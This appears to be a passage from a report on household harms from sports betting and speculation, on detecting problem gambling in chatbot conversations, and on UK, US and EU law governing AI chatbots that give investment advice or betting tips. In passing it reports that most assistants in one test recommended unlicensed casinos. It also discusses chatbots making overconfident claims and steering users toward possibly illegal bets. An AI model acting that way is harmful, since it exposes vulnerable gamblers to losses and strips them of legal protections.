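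The estimates in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* changed before publication. In the 2026 journal version, legal betting of any kind lowers credit scores by 0.7 points, but adding online betting where people could already bet in person lowers them by about 12. In the 2024 version's data, only ten states had introduced in-person betting before online betting, most of them shortly before, so the 12-point estimate may depend heavily on a few states.

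*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), by Federal Reserve Bank of New York researchers, reports a smaller effect on credit scores. The median score fell by about 1 point after mobile betting became legal. The share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.7%. Borrowers under 40 accounted for the increase.

Legalisation led 3.1% of people to take up betting. Dividing the overall rise in late payment, 0.31 percentage points, by that share gives a rise of 10 points among new bettors, roughly double the usual rate. Goss and Mangrum call this a rough calculation, and it may be too high because they counted only people who made a deposit in a given quarter. Baker and colleagues found that 7.65% of households bet at some point, and using that figure would make the rise about 4 points.

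Another of their results is harder to explain. In counties just across the border from a legal state, the increase in betting was about 15% as large as in the legal state, but the increase in late payment was 58% as large. If the increase in new bettors was also about 15% as large, late payment among them would have to rise by almost 40 percentage points to account for the overall increase. People who travel to bet may be unusually heavy gamblers, but something other than betting may also have contributed.

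Betting losses can leave people unable to meet basic needs. *Wagering the Bread Money* (Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer, 2026) estimates that legalising betting in nine states left 284,000 more households without enough food. The effect lasted three to five months during each American football season. This timing strengthens the case that betting was the cause, because a general economic downturn wouldn't follow the football calendar.

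The evidence on suicide is weaker. Hollenbeck and colleagues describe a study by Taylor and others that found more calls to gambling helplines after states legalised online gambling, but inconclusive evidence of more suicides. Suicide is rare enough that a real effect could be hard to detect in state totals.

These studies measure the effects of sportsbooks, so they can't show what prediction markets do to household finances. Kalshi has offered contracts on sport since January 2025, including in states without legal sportsbooks, which leaves few states for comparison and makes its effects harder to study. Someone can chase losses as easily with 55-cent contracts as with bets at -110, so there is no obvious reason to expect less harm from the same amount of trading.

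### Losses from speculation

Most people who trade over short periods with borrowed money also lose. Contracts for difference are leveraged contracts that pay out the change in an asset's price. When the European Union's markets regulator restricted them in 2018, it cited national studies in which 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer. India's securities regulator reported in 2024 that 93% of individuals who traded share-based futures and options lost money over three years.

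Persistence doesn't seem to help day traders. In *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's stock futures market between 2013 and 2015. Of the 1,551 who traded on more than 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. The researchers found no evidence that the traders learned to do better. If a user asks an assistant for a plan to day trade for a living, the assistant can give these odds with much more confidence than it can predict tomorrow's price.

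The loss rate is similar to that of online gambling. Christine Clark of the University of California San Diego describes payment records from 717,724 American online gamblers, 96% of whom appeared to have lost money. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed, since many may have lost only what they could afford.

Trading and gambling also attract some of the same people. In Baker and colleagues' data, 28.4% of sports bettors had bought cryptocurrency, compared with 13.1% of other people. In a 2019 study, Devin Mills and Lia Nower surveyed 876 Americans who gambled at least monthly. More than half had traded cryptocurrency in the past year, and those with more severe gambling problems traded more. The participants came from an online recruitment site, so the share among all regular gamblers may be lower.

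Some people appear to switch between betting and speculation. Deposits with cryptocurrency exchanges fell slightly after states legalised sports betting, and earlier studies cited by Baker and colleagues found that investors traded less when lottery jackpots were large. If an assistant refuses to suggest a parlay to someone who is chasing losses but recommends a meme coin, it has probably not reduced the danger.

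### What a conversation can reveal

Unlike a bookmaker, an assistant usually can't see a user's deposits, but the user may tell it the reasons for them, which a bookmaker can't see. The table pairs the subjects of the nine PGSI questions with invented examples of what a user might write.

| Subject of the question | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Betting more than one can afford to lose | "It's the rent money, so it has to be a safe pick." |
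| Needing bigger bets for the same excitement | "$20 bets don't do anything for me now." |
| Going back another day to win back losses | "I'm down $400 since Sunday. What gets it back?" |
| Borrowing or selling things to gamble | "Can I fund my account with a payday loan?" |
| Feeling that one may have a problem | "Is it normal to bet every day?" |
| Criticism from other people | "My wife thinks I should stop." |
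| Guilt about gambling | "I feel awful about last night's bets." |
| Stress or other health problems | "I can't sleep until this game is settled." |
| Financial problems at home | "We're two months behind on the mortgage." |

None of these messages is enough to calculate a PGSI score. The index measures how often something has happened over a year, and a person who answers "sometimes" to seven of the nine questions and "never" to the rest scores only 7. It can also miss warning signs that are obvious in a conversation. For example, its question about chasing losses is about going back another day, so someone who wants to win back tonight's losses tonight could truthfully answer "never".

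An assistant can learn more from several messages than from one. A user who asks for a $50 pick at seven o'clock, a $110 pick at eight and a $240 pick at nine fits the pattern of someone chasing losses, even though they haven't mentioned a loss. An assistant will miss this pattern if it handles each question separately or can't remember earlier conversations.

### How well software detects these signs

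In *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, Smith, Reiter and Peters (2023) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to distinguish posts showing signs of problem gambling from ordinary gambling posts. They collected 504 posts from a German gambling forum and labelled 138 as showing signs of problem gambling, such as debts, failed attempts to stop or a belief in hot streaks, and 348 as ordinary.

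The headline results are a precision of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.71. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really show signs of a problem. Recall is the share of problem posts that the model flags, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The two headline figures come from different versions of the model:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
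| Highest precision | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Highest F1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The first version rarely raised a false alarm but missed about four in ten problem posts. The second found nine in ten problem posts, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong. Smith and colleagues averaged these scores over five rounds of testing, and the results varied a lot between rounds, as expected with so few posts.

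Precision would also fall in ordinary use. Both versions were given equal numbers of problem and ordinary posts, but problem messages are probably much rarer in real conversations. If 40 of every 1,000 messages about betting showed signs of a problem and the error rates stayed the same, the first version would flag 24 of them and about 30 ordinary messages, so more than half its flags would be wrong. The second would flag 36 of them and about 560 ordinary messages.

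Many of the model's false alarms came from customers complaining that a casino hadn't paid their winnings, because they wrote about money, problems and help just as people with gambling problems did. The model also missed some posts that explicitly mentioned gambling addiction.

Today's assistants are much more capable than BERT and would probably avoid many of these errors. Unlike a forum classifier, they can also ask the user questions. If a user asks how to win back $400, an assistant can ask whether losing another $400 would leave the rent unpaid. If the assistant wrongly suspects a gambling problem, an ordinary bettor only has to answer one unnecessary question. The same mistake would be much worse for the bettor if the system blocked users or sent every flagged person to a helpline.

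## The law on recommending investments

A human financial adviser who is asked "I have £5,000, should I buy this stock?" must by law find out about the person before recommending anything. A chatbot can answer immediately, and whether the company that runs it has the same duty depends on how specific and personal the answer is, and on whether giving such answers counts as part of the company's business.

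### When an answer counts as advice

Financial regulators license activities such as arranging trades or advising on shares. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a regulator's permission from those that don't. In Britain, giving regulated advice without permission is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

Laws on investment advice usually apply when someone makes a personal recommendation, which is advice to buy, sell or hold a particular investment that the adviser presents as suited to one person or bases on that person's circumstances. The same answer can count as advice in one place but not in another because legal definitions differ.

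| Possible answer | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company made £40 million last year, and your broker charges £6 a trade." | No | No | No |
| "For long-term savings, a cheap, broad fund is safer than one share." | No | Yes | No |
| "Yes, buy it. The share is cheap at today's price." | Yes | Yes | Only if it seems meant for this user in particular |
| "You have no debts and a steady job, so put the £5,000 into it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

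The American definition is the widest because it includes advice about types of securities as well as particular ones. The British column shows the rule for a company that the FCA has not authorised. In 2018 the Treasury narrowed regulated advice to personal recommendations, but only for firms with FCA authorisation. For everyone else, advice on the merits of buying any particular share still counts as regulated advice. Mills summarises the British rule as one about personal recommendations, which understates how much it covers when a technology company gives the advice.

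A "yes" in the table doesn't necessarily mean the company needs a licence, because each legal system also has exclusions and a test of whether the company is in the business of advising.

### What suitability requires

Suitability is an adviser's duty to recommend only what fits the client. In Britain and the EU, an authorised adviser has to learn the client's aims, willingness to take risks, experience of investing, and finances, including how large a loss they could bear. An adviser who can't get this information must not make a recommendation. American advisers must make reasonable inquiries into a client's finances and goals.

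The £5,000 request contains almost none of this. Suppose one person who sends it has £60,000 in savings and no debts. Another has only the £5,000 and owes £4,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. Both buy the share, and it falls by 40%. Each loses £2,000, which is about 3% of the first person's savings and 40% of the second's. The second person also still owes £4,000, and paying off the card would have saved them about £1,000 a year in interest, whatever the share did.

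The second person might enjoy taking risks but still couldn't afford the loss, so advisers treat capacity for loss separately from appetite for risk.

A chatbot could ask about debts and savings before it answers, but it often gets to reply only once, since investors in the Bayreuth experiment most often sent a single message. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may know more about a user's money than a new adviser would, but the company behind it has no duty to check that information or record how it affected the answer.

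Asking about a user's debts and income also makes the company more likely to fall under regulation, because an assistant that asks and then recommends the share has clearly made a personal recommendation. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason not to ask the questions that would most improve the advice.

The suitability duty mainly protects people from losses they can't bear. It doesn't require an adviser to beat the market. A small holding in a fairly priced share can suit a wealthy client who understands the risk, even if nobody has reason to expect it to outperform. A suitable recommendation can therefore still be a poor way to seek a quick profit.

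### Guidance and targeted support in Britain

British regulators use the word "guidance" for help that stops short of a recommendation, such as explaining how shares work or listing funds that charge less than 0.2% a year. Anyone may give guidance. Full advice is expensive, and Mills reports that only about 9% of consumers receive it.

Targeted support, which British firms have been able to offer since April 2026, falls between the two. An authorised firm defines a group of customers with something in common and makes one recommendation designed for the whole group. For example, a bank could define a group of customers who hold at least a year's spending in cash and have no expensive debt, and suggest that they move some of the cash into a diversified fund. The firm doesn't have to examine each customer's full circumstances, as it would for individual advice.

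Targeted support wouldn't help much with the £5,000 request. The user wants a verdict on one share, but a recommendation meant for a whole group would more likely be to diversify. A general-purpose chatbot also can't offer targeted support unless the company behind it gets authorisation.

A company needs authorisation only if it carries on a regulated activity "by way of business", which Mills says means acting continuously and for commercial purposes. For advice on shares, a 2001 Treasury order sets a stricter test, which requires the regulated activity to be a business in its own right. A friend who recommends a share over dinner clearly doesn't meet this test. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions is harder to classify, because it runs a business and its product gives advice, but few customers pay mainly for advice on shares. Personal finance questions of any kind were rare in Anthropic's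 sample of conversations with Claude.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The FCA published the Mills Review in July 2026. Its first recommendation was that the FCA examine how general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter affect consumers. Mills wanted this done within three to six months, so by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would look at how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and at the risk of harm. Lawyers would examine how the line between advice and guidance applies to conversations, and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

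Mills's reasoning depends on how much the AI does for the user. When a person uses a chatbot only to look things up, the current rules work well. Problems begin when the AI compares options and recommends one, even though the person still makes the decision. The recommendation may resemble regulated advice, but the company supplying it is unregulated. Banks told the review that they can't offer similarly personal help without meeting rules that AI companies don't face.

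Mills also worried about how AI companies will make money. If they come to rely on referral fees or paid placement, they could be doing much the same work as a regulated broker before any regulator responds. The review suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers in the longer term, including under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury subject a specific activity to rules without requiring full authorisation.

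The FCA doesn't have to follow any of this (Insurance Journal, 2026). *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that peers in the House of Lords pressed it on the issue in September. In October, FCA executive Jessica Rusu set out its position in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but doesn't identify the one it left out.

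The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Rusu acknowledged that AI can blur this boundary. She asked AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The request is not a rule and has no deadline.

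Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not press for new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA had already said it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. The Treasury defines the perimeter and the FCA can only recommend changes to it, so Woodroffe's statement appears to rule out one of the three outcomes Mills wanted the FCA to consider. Ministers could still act without a recommendation from the FCA.

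Under this position, the treatment of the £5,000 request depends on where the user types it. A stock-picking app and ChatGPT could run the same model and give the same answer, yet the FCA would probably expect only the app's owner to have a licence. This is partly defensible, because someone who opens an advice app has more reason to expect professional advice. But many users expect the same of chatbots, and they lose just as much if they are wrong.

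The FCA took a firmer line on AI agents in November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agents may need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as their features change. The main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) adds that a technology firm can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a mere provider.

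An assistant that tells the user to buy a share is outside the FCA's remit, according to the FCA, but one that also places the order may fall within it.

### Do chatbots already cross the line?

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the lawyer Gareth Fatchett says he thinks the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny. He points out that the FCA accepts that people use general-purpose AI to make investment decisions and warns them that the answers may be wrong or out of date, yet it maintains that they aren't receiving regulated advice. To test that claim, he asked several widely available models for specific financial advice.

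British case law gives his view some support. In 1998 the High Court considered Market Wizard, a computer program that told its buyers when to trade options, and held that the company selling it was giving investment advice, even though no human adviser had looked at any customer's trades. A company can therefore advise through software, and a chatbot that replies "Yes, buy it" has given an opinion on the merits of a particular share. The definition that applies to unauthorised companies doesn't require the answer to be personal.

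However, Market Wizard's seller had no other business, whereas an AI company can argue that its share tips are a by-product of a service people use to write emails and code. That argument gets weaker when the company adds a finance section to its product, as Perplexity has done with its pages of share prices and analysis.

Two exclusions might also protect AI companies. One covers written advice in periodicals and regularly updated news or information services, as long as the service's main purpose isn't to give investment advice or lead people to trade. A general-purpose chatbot easily meets the purpose condition, but it is less clear whether it counts as a news or information service. The other covers advice from an overseas company to someone in Britain who approached it without unlawful solicitation. A Londoner who types a question into a chatbot run from California has arguably done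 so.

The wording of the law therefore supports Fatchett on whether chatbots give advice, but leaves the FCA reasonable grounds for saying the companies don't need a licence. Until a British court decides how the business test and the exclusions apply, the distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools is the FCA's reading of the law, which the FCA could change without new legislation.

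### Publishers and advisers in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, whether in person or through publications. Under 1987 guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compensation can be any economic benefit, and a person who gives specific advice on more than rare occasions is in the business of advising, even if most of their income comes from something else.

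On that reading, a company that charges for a chatbot and regularly lets it answer requests like the £5,000 one seems to qualify. The SEC also accepts that software can give investment advice. Since 2002 it has had a registration rule for advisers who work through interactive websites, where software produces advice from personal information each client supplies. A chatbot does much the same when it answers someone who has just explained their finances.

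An AI company's best defence is the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC*. The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after several convictions, including one for misusing a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled in Lowe's favour because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice.

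Under the Court's reasoning, a publication must meet three conditions to qualify for the exclusion. Its advice must be impersonal, meaning that the publisher doesn't fit it to a subscriber's own portfolio or needs. Its commentary must be disinterested, which rules out promotion by someone with a stake in the shares. And it must come out regularly, rather than in bulletins timed to move or exploit the market.

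In 2024 a federal court applied the exclusion for publishers to Seeking Alpha, a website that sells share ratings and analysis. Seeking Alpha gives a share the same rating for everyone who looks it up, whether they are retired or have just borrowed money to trade. This is true even for subscribers who use the site to follow their own holdings, a feature that makes the service look personal.

The same argument could apply to some of a chatbot's answers. If thousands of people ask whether a famous share is overpriced and all get roughly the same analysis, each answer resembles an article that the reader requested. The argument fails once the answer depends on the user. If the chatbot would tell the person with £60,000 to buy and the person with the credit card debt to wait, it is tailoring its advice to the individual, which the Court said a publisher doesn't do. Telling both of them to buy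 would give the chatbot a better claim to be a publisher, but it would be worse advice.

Chatbots also fit the other two conditions poorly. A chatbot has no regular schedule because it writes each answer when the user asks, often minutes after news about the share. If the company earns a fee when the user opens an account with a particular broker, the chatbot's commentary may not be disinterested.

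Two cases from 2000 suggest where courts might draw the line. In one, a federal judge refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Yun Soo Oh Park, an online stock picker known as Tokyo Joe. Park claimed to be a publisher, but the SEC alleged that he also gave members individual advice. In the other, *CFTC v. Vartuli*, an appeals court considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow its signals without question. The court held that signals used this way worked as commands and lacked the constitutional protection speech normally has. Futures come under a different statute from securities, but by the same logic "put $5,000 into this now" would have less protection than an analysis that leaves the decision to the user.

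The Constitution may still limit what the SEC can do. Three justices in *Lowe* thought the Act covered the newsletters, but that stopping Lowe from publishing them would violate his freedom of speech. They distinguished between exercising judgment for a particular client, which the government can license like any other profession, and speaking to the public. Under their approach too, the outcome depends on whether the advice is tailored to a client.

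American financial regulators have mostly focused on firms they already supervise. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use on customers. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned its members in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act beyond the authority a user meant to give them. A broker that puts a chatbot in its app has to take that warning into account, but FINRA's rules don't bind an AI company that isn't a broker.

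The Federal Trade Commission can stop deceptive practices by almost any company, licensed or not. It defines these as claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising an AI "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human lawyer without testing whether it performed as well. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A company that advertises its assistant as a match for a professional adviser, or as able to beat the market, would likewise need evidence for that claim.

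It is less clear whether the FTC could treat a chatbot's own words as deception. If an assistant calls a share "a sure thing", the user is likely to be misled about something important. But the company didn't write that sentence and may have trained the model to avoid such claims. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the company knew its assistant often made overconfident claims and did nothing about them.

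### Personal recommendations in the EU

EU law regulates investment advice under a directive known as MiFID II. An answer is a personal recommendation if it meets all of these conditions:

- It recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding.
- It concerns a particular financial instrument.
- The recipient is an investor or potential investor.
- The adviser presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances.
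- The adviser doesn't issue it exclusively to the public.

Replying "Yes, buy it" to the £5,000 request clearly meets every condition except the fourth, which is in doubt because the user has mentioned an amount but nothing about their finances or aims. If the assistant replies that £5,000 is a sensible sum to put into this share, it has used what the user disclosed, and the answer starts to look personal. Asking about savings and debts first would remove most of the doubt about whether the answer is personal.

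A disclaimer such as "This is not financial advice" may correct a user's expectations, but it doesn't necessarily stop a personal recommendation from counting as advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained in a 2023 briefing that a firm can give advice even while stating that it doesn't. This complicates an approach based on disclaimers, like the FCA's.

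MiFID II requires firms whose regular business is providing investment services to be authorised, but it exempts people who advise in the course of another profession if nobody pays them specifically for the advice. The exemption fits an accountant who mentions a fund while preparing a tax return. A chatbot company could argue that a general subscription isn't payment for advice either, though running a chatbot may not be the kind of professional activity the exemption covers.

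ESMA has addressed banks and investors more directly than AI companies. In May 2024 it told investment firms that their duties under MiFID II apply in full when they use AI, and that management remains responsible for the results. The statement also covers employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT without their employer's approval. If a bank adviser pastes the £5,000 request into a chatbot and reads the answer to a customer, the bank has given the advice and must meet the suitability rules.

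In March 2025 ESMA warned retail investors about using public AI tools themselves. It explained that the tools' answers may be inaccurate or out of date, and that regulators don't authorise or supervise the tools, so their providers have no duty to act in a user's best interests. Investors therefore have to judge for themselves answers that a regulated firm would have had to check.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not recommending investments.

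### Coins

Different rules apply if the £5,000 request is about a crypto token instead of a share. The EU regulates personal advice on most crypto tokens and requires providers to assess suitability. Britain's rules on investment advice don't cover bitcoin, although the FCA restricts how companies promote it. In the US, the Advisers Act applies only to securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical meme coins aren't securities. An AI company therefore runs less risk under British and American advice law if its assistant recommends a meme coin than if it recommends a share in a large, profitable company.

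## The law on betting tips and prediction markets

In Britain, a company whose business is recommending shares needs a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority, but one that recommends bets generally needs no licence of any kind, even though its customers can lose their whole stake in an evening.

### Tipsters in Britain

British rules on investment advice apply only to the kinds of investment the Treasury has listed, such as shares, bonds and options. An ordinary fixed-odds bet isn't on the list, so people who recommend one don't have to check whether the customer can afford to lose.

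Under the Gambling Act 2005, a company needs a licence from the Gambling Commission to accept bets, run a casino or operate an exchange where customers bet against each other. A tipster, who sells or publishes predictions, does none of these things, and neither does a chatbot that only names a team to bet on. A chatbot that also placed the bet might count as a betting intermediary, which needs a licence.

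Licensed online bookmakers have duties similar to part of the suitability requirement. They must verify that customers are at least 18, take part in the self-exclusion scheme GamStop and look for signs of harm. Since February 2025 they have also had to check for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. An AI company has no such duty, even if a user has just told its assistant about unpaid rent. Users also lose these protections if they follow an assistant's recommendation to an unlicensed casino, and most assistants in Investigate Europe's test recommended one.

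Affiliates, the websites that earn commission by sending customers to bookmakers, don't need a licence either. The Gambling Commission holds the bookmaker responsible for them. In 2017 the Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the advertising industry's code, ruled against four gambling companies, including Ladbrokes, over an affiliate's fake news story about a man who paid off his debts by gambling. The code bans advertisements that present gambling as a solution to money problems or that appeal strongly to children. If a bookmaker paid an AI company for each new customer, the bookmaker would probably also be responsible for the assistant's recommendations.

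It is a criminal offence for anyone, paid or not, to advertise unlicensed gambling or, with a few exceptions, to invite a person under 18 to gamble. The Gambling Act's definition of advertising includes doing anything to encourage people to use a gambling service. A chatbot's description of an unlicensed casino as "great for novice gamblers" seems to fit that definition. But Parliament had human publishers in mind, and no British court appears to have decided whether a company encourages gambling when its software picks the casino.

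Consumer law also covers tipsters. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for them. The Act also bans any claim that a product can help people win games of chance, such as roulette. Sport probably isn't a game of chance, so the same claim about football tips is illegal only if it is misleading. Neither rule stops a company from selling bad picks if it is honest about them.

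### What British officials have said about chatbots

In March 2026 the Gambling Commission told Peigné and Portocarrero that protecting people from unlicensed overseas operators was a priority. RPC's *UK Gambling Commission warns social media platforms over illegal gambling ads* (2026) reports that the Commission has also accused social media companies of "turning a blind eye" to illegal operators. Henrietta Bowden-Jones, the government's clinical adviser on gambling harm, has said that no chatbot should be allowed to promote unlicensed casinos, according to CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling*.

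In late May a member of Parliament asked how the government would stop AI tools from directing people to such sites. The minister Ian Murray replied in June, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act "must protect all users from illegal content".

This may cover less than it seems to, because a recommendation of an unlicensed casino isn't clearly illegal content under the Act. When Parliament passed the Act in 2023, it listed priority offences that companies must actively guard against. The list included unauthorised promotion of investments but not the advertising of unlicensed gambling. Murray added that ministers would go further if they saw evidence that it was needed.

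### When a sports result is a financial contract

In Britain, a bet on a football match can fall under financial law. For example, a spread-betting firm might offer to sell total goals at 2.8, and a customer might buy at £50 a goal. The customer wins £60 (1.2 times £50) if the match has four goals and loses £140 if it has none. British law classes this bet as a contract for difference, and the FCA regulates the firm. Someone who recommends the bet is therefore giving investment advice, while someone who recommends a fixed-odds bet on three or more goals in the same match is only giving a tip.

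The classification also varies by country. Betfair, a British exchange where customers bet against each other, operates under a gambling licence. Kalshi runs a similar business in the United States under a licence from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat.

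Kalshi argues that states can't apply their gambling laws to its sports contracts because the contracts are swaps. Federal law gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on the exchanges it licenses, and since 2010 the definition of a swap has included contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi says a contract on the winner of a championship qualifies because a championship brings money to hotels and sponsors. States respond that such a contract is a sports bet and that Kalshi needs their permission to offer it.

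Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* lists eleven states, including Texas, that ban sports betting entirely. Most states that allow it require bettors to be at least 21, while Kalshi accepts customers at 18. An exchange can list a new contract without prior approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the law. The Ohio Attorney General (2026) argues in a court brief that Kalshi's position would leave sports betting largely unregulated.

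Three federal appeals courts had ruled by early November 2026:

| Court | States in the case | Ruling on Kalshi's sports contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, April | New Jersey | Probably swaps, so federal law overrides state gambling law |
| Ninth Circuit, August | Nevada | Probably not swaps, so state gambling law applies |
| Sixth Circuit, September | Ohio and Tennessee | Kalshi hasn't shown that they are swaps, and state law would apply even if they were |

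The Third Circuit read the definition literally. According to Manatt, the Ninth Circuit thought this reading could bring bingo and ping-pong under a federal derivatives regulator. It pointed out that swaps usually transfer an existing risk, such as a farmer's exposure to bad weather, whereas Kalshi's contracts create a new risk for people who had none. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) is harder to overturn because it includes an alternative ruling, so Kalshi would have to win on both points.

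The CFTC has tried to settle the matter in Kalshi's favour. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it. Under these rules, a Kalshi contract on a game would be a swap, but a sportsbook bet on the same team would not. Courts don't have to accept the CFTC's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

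The Ninth Circuit had also relied on a CFTC regulation that barred exchanges from listing contracts on gaming. On 4 December the CFTC approved a rule amending the regulation, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The change may weaken that part of the court's reasoning, but not its interpretation of "swap".

All three appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders, so the underlying lawsuits continue. Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, and New Jersey asked the Supreme Court in September to review the Third Circuit's decision. Vladeck (2026) counts three requests for Supreme Court review from two of the cases in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. In late October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop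 the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

The result could also determine who may give advice. A person in the business of advising others on swaps generally has to register with the CFTC as a commodity trading advisor. The CFTC exempts advisers who neither control customers' accounts nor tailor advice to individuals. If Kalshi's contracts are swaps, an assistant that gives everyone the same pick might qualify for this exemption, but one that recommends an amount based on the user's savings might not. Recommending an amount for a sportsbook bet in the same way wouldn't require this registration.

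### Election bets in Texas

British bookmakers openly take bets on elections. In autumn 2026, the Gambling Commission reported that courts had sentenced three people for cheating over general election bets. In Texas, betting on an election is itself a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500.

The Texas penal code defines a bet as an agreement to win or lose something of value "solely or partially by chance". A trader could argue that skill decides an election contract, but the state's ban names elections and would have little effect if that argument usually worked. Federal law offers a stronger defence. A Senate race can change taxes and spending, so a contract on it fits the definition of a swap better than a contract on a basketball game does. None of the three appeals courts has settled this point, and none of them covers Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. Meggesto (2026), in *Ninth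 Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*, notes that the Ninth Circuit sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court. Prem and Kshirsagar argue for treating the Texas ban as in force until a court decides otherwise.

Since January 2026, a second Texas law has barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a user who loses money can't sue under it. A company gets 60 days to fix a violation before it faces a penalty, which can reach $200,000 if the violation can't be fixed.

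Prem and Kshirsagar leave open whether sending Texans to Kalshi breaks this law. The difficulty is intent. Texas criminal law distinguishes between causing a result intentionally, which means wanting it, and causing it knowingly, which means being aware that it is reasonably certain. If courts apply that distinction here, a company that reads the Princeton results and changes nothing may know that its chatbot directs Texans to an illegal bet but not intend it to do so.

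An attorney general would therefore look for evidence of purpose. An instruction to promote prediction markets in Texas would be strong evidence, as would a decision to drop a warning because it reduced sign-ups. A deal to display a prediction market's odds is weaker evidence, because a company can have lawful reasons to show prices. The chatbots' ability to describe the Texas ban when asked also matters, because it suggests a warning would have been easy to add. Juries often infer intent from what people continue to do after learning the consequences.

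The company could reply that it sincerely believed federal law permits these bets, and so never aimed to encourage a crime. It could also invoke freedom of speech. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration only by reading it narrowly, as a ban on purposefully soliciting or assisting specific illegal acts. A Texas court might read the AI law the same way, in which case naming an exchange in reply to a question might not violate it.

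### What an AI company could be liable for

A losing pick is weak grounds for a lawsuit, because even a pick with a 55% chance of winning loses 45% of the time. In Britain, a user who sued for negligence would have to show that the company took responsibility for the advice and that relying on it was reasonable, which a clear disclaimer makes harder. A claim would be stronger if the assistant had invented a player's injury or given a false price, since those are errors of fact.

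In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, partly on the theory that its app was a defective product. American bettors couldn't easily bring the same kind of claim, because product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Naming a betting venue probably carries the most legal risk for an AI company, because the laws on promoting illegal gambling are about where people bet. The company can also check a regulator's register in advance, so if its assistant calls an unlicensed casino licensed, the company can't defend the mistake as a reasonable forecast.

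Advice on how much to stake may do the most damage to the user, but gambling law sets almost no standard for it. The closest British precedent is a case against the bookmaker William Hill. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer with a gambling problem, asked William Hill to bar him from betting by telephone, and it failed to do so. In 2008 the courts found that it had breached a duty to him but awarded no damages for his losses, because he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. A user who sued an AI company over a recommended stake would face the same argument, and unlike William Hill, the AI company wouldn't have taken the bet. The case for liability would be stronger if the user had said the money was for rent and the assistant still suggested a larger bet.

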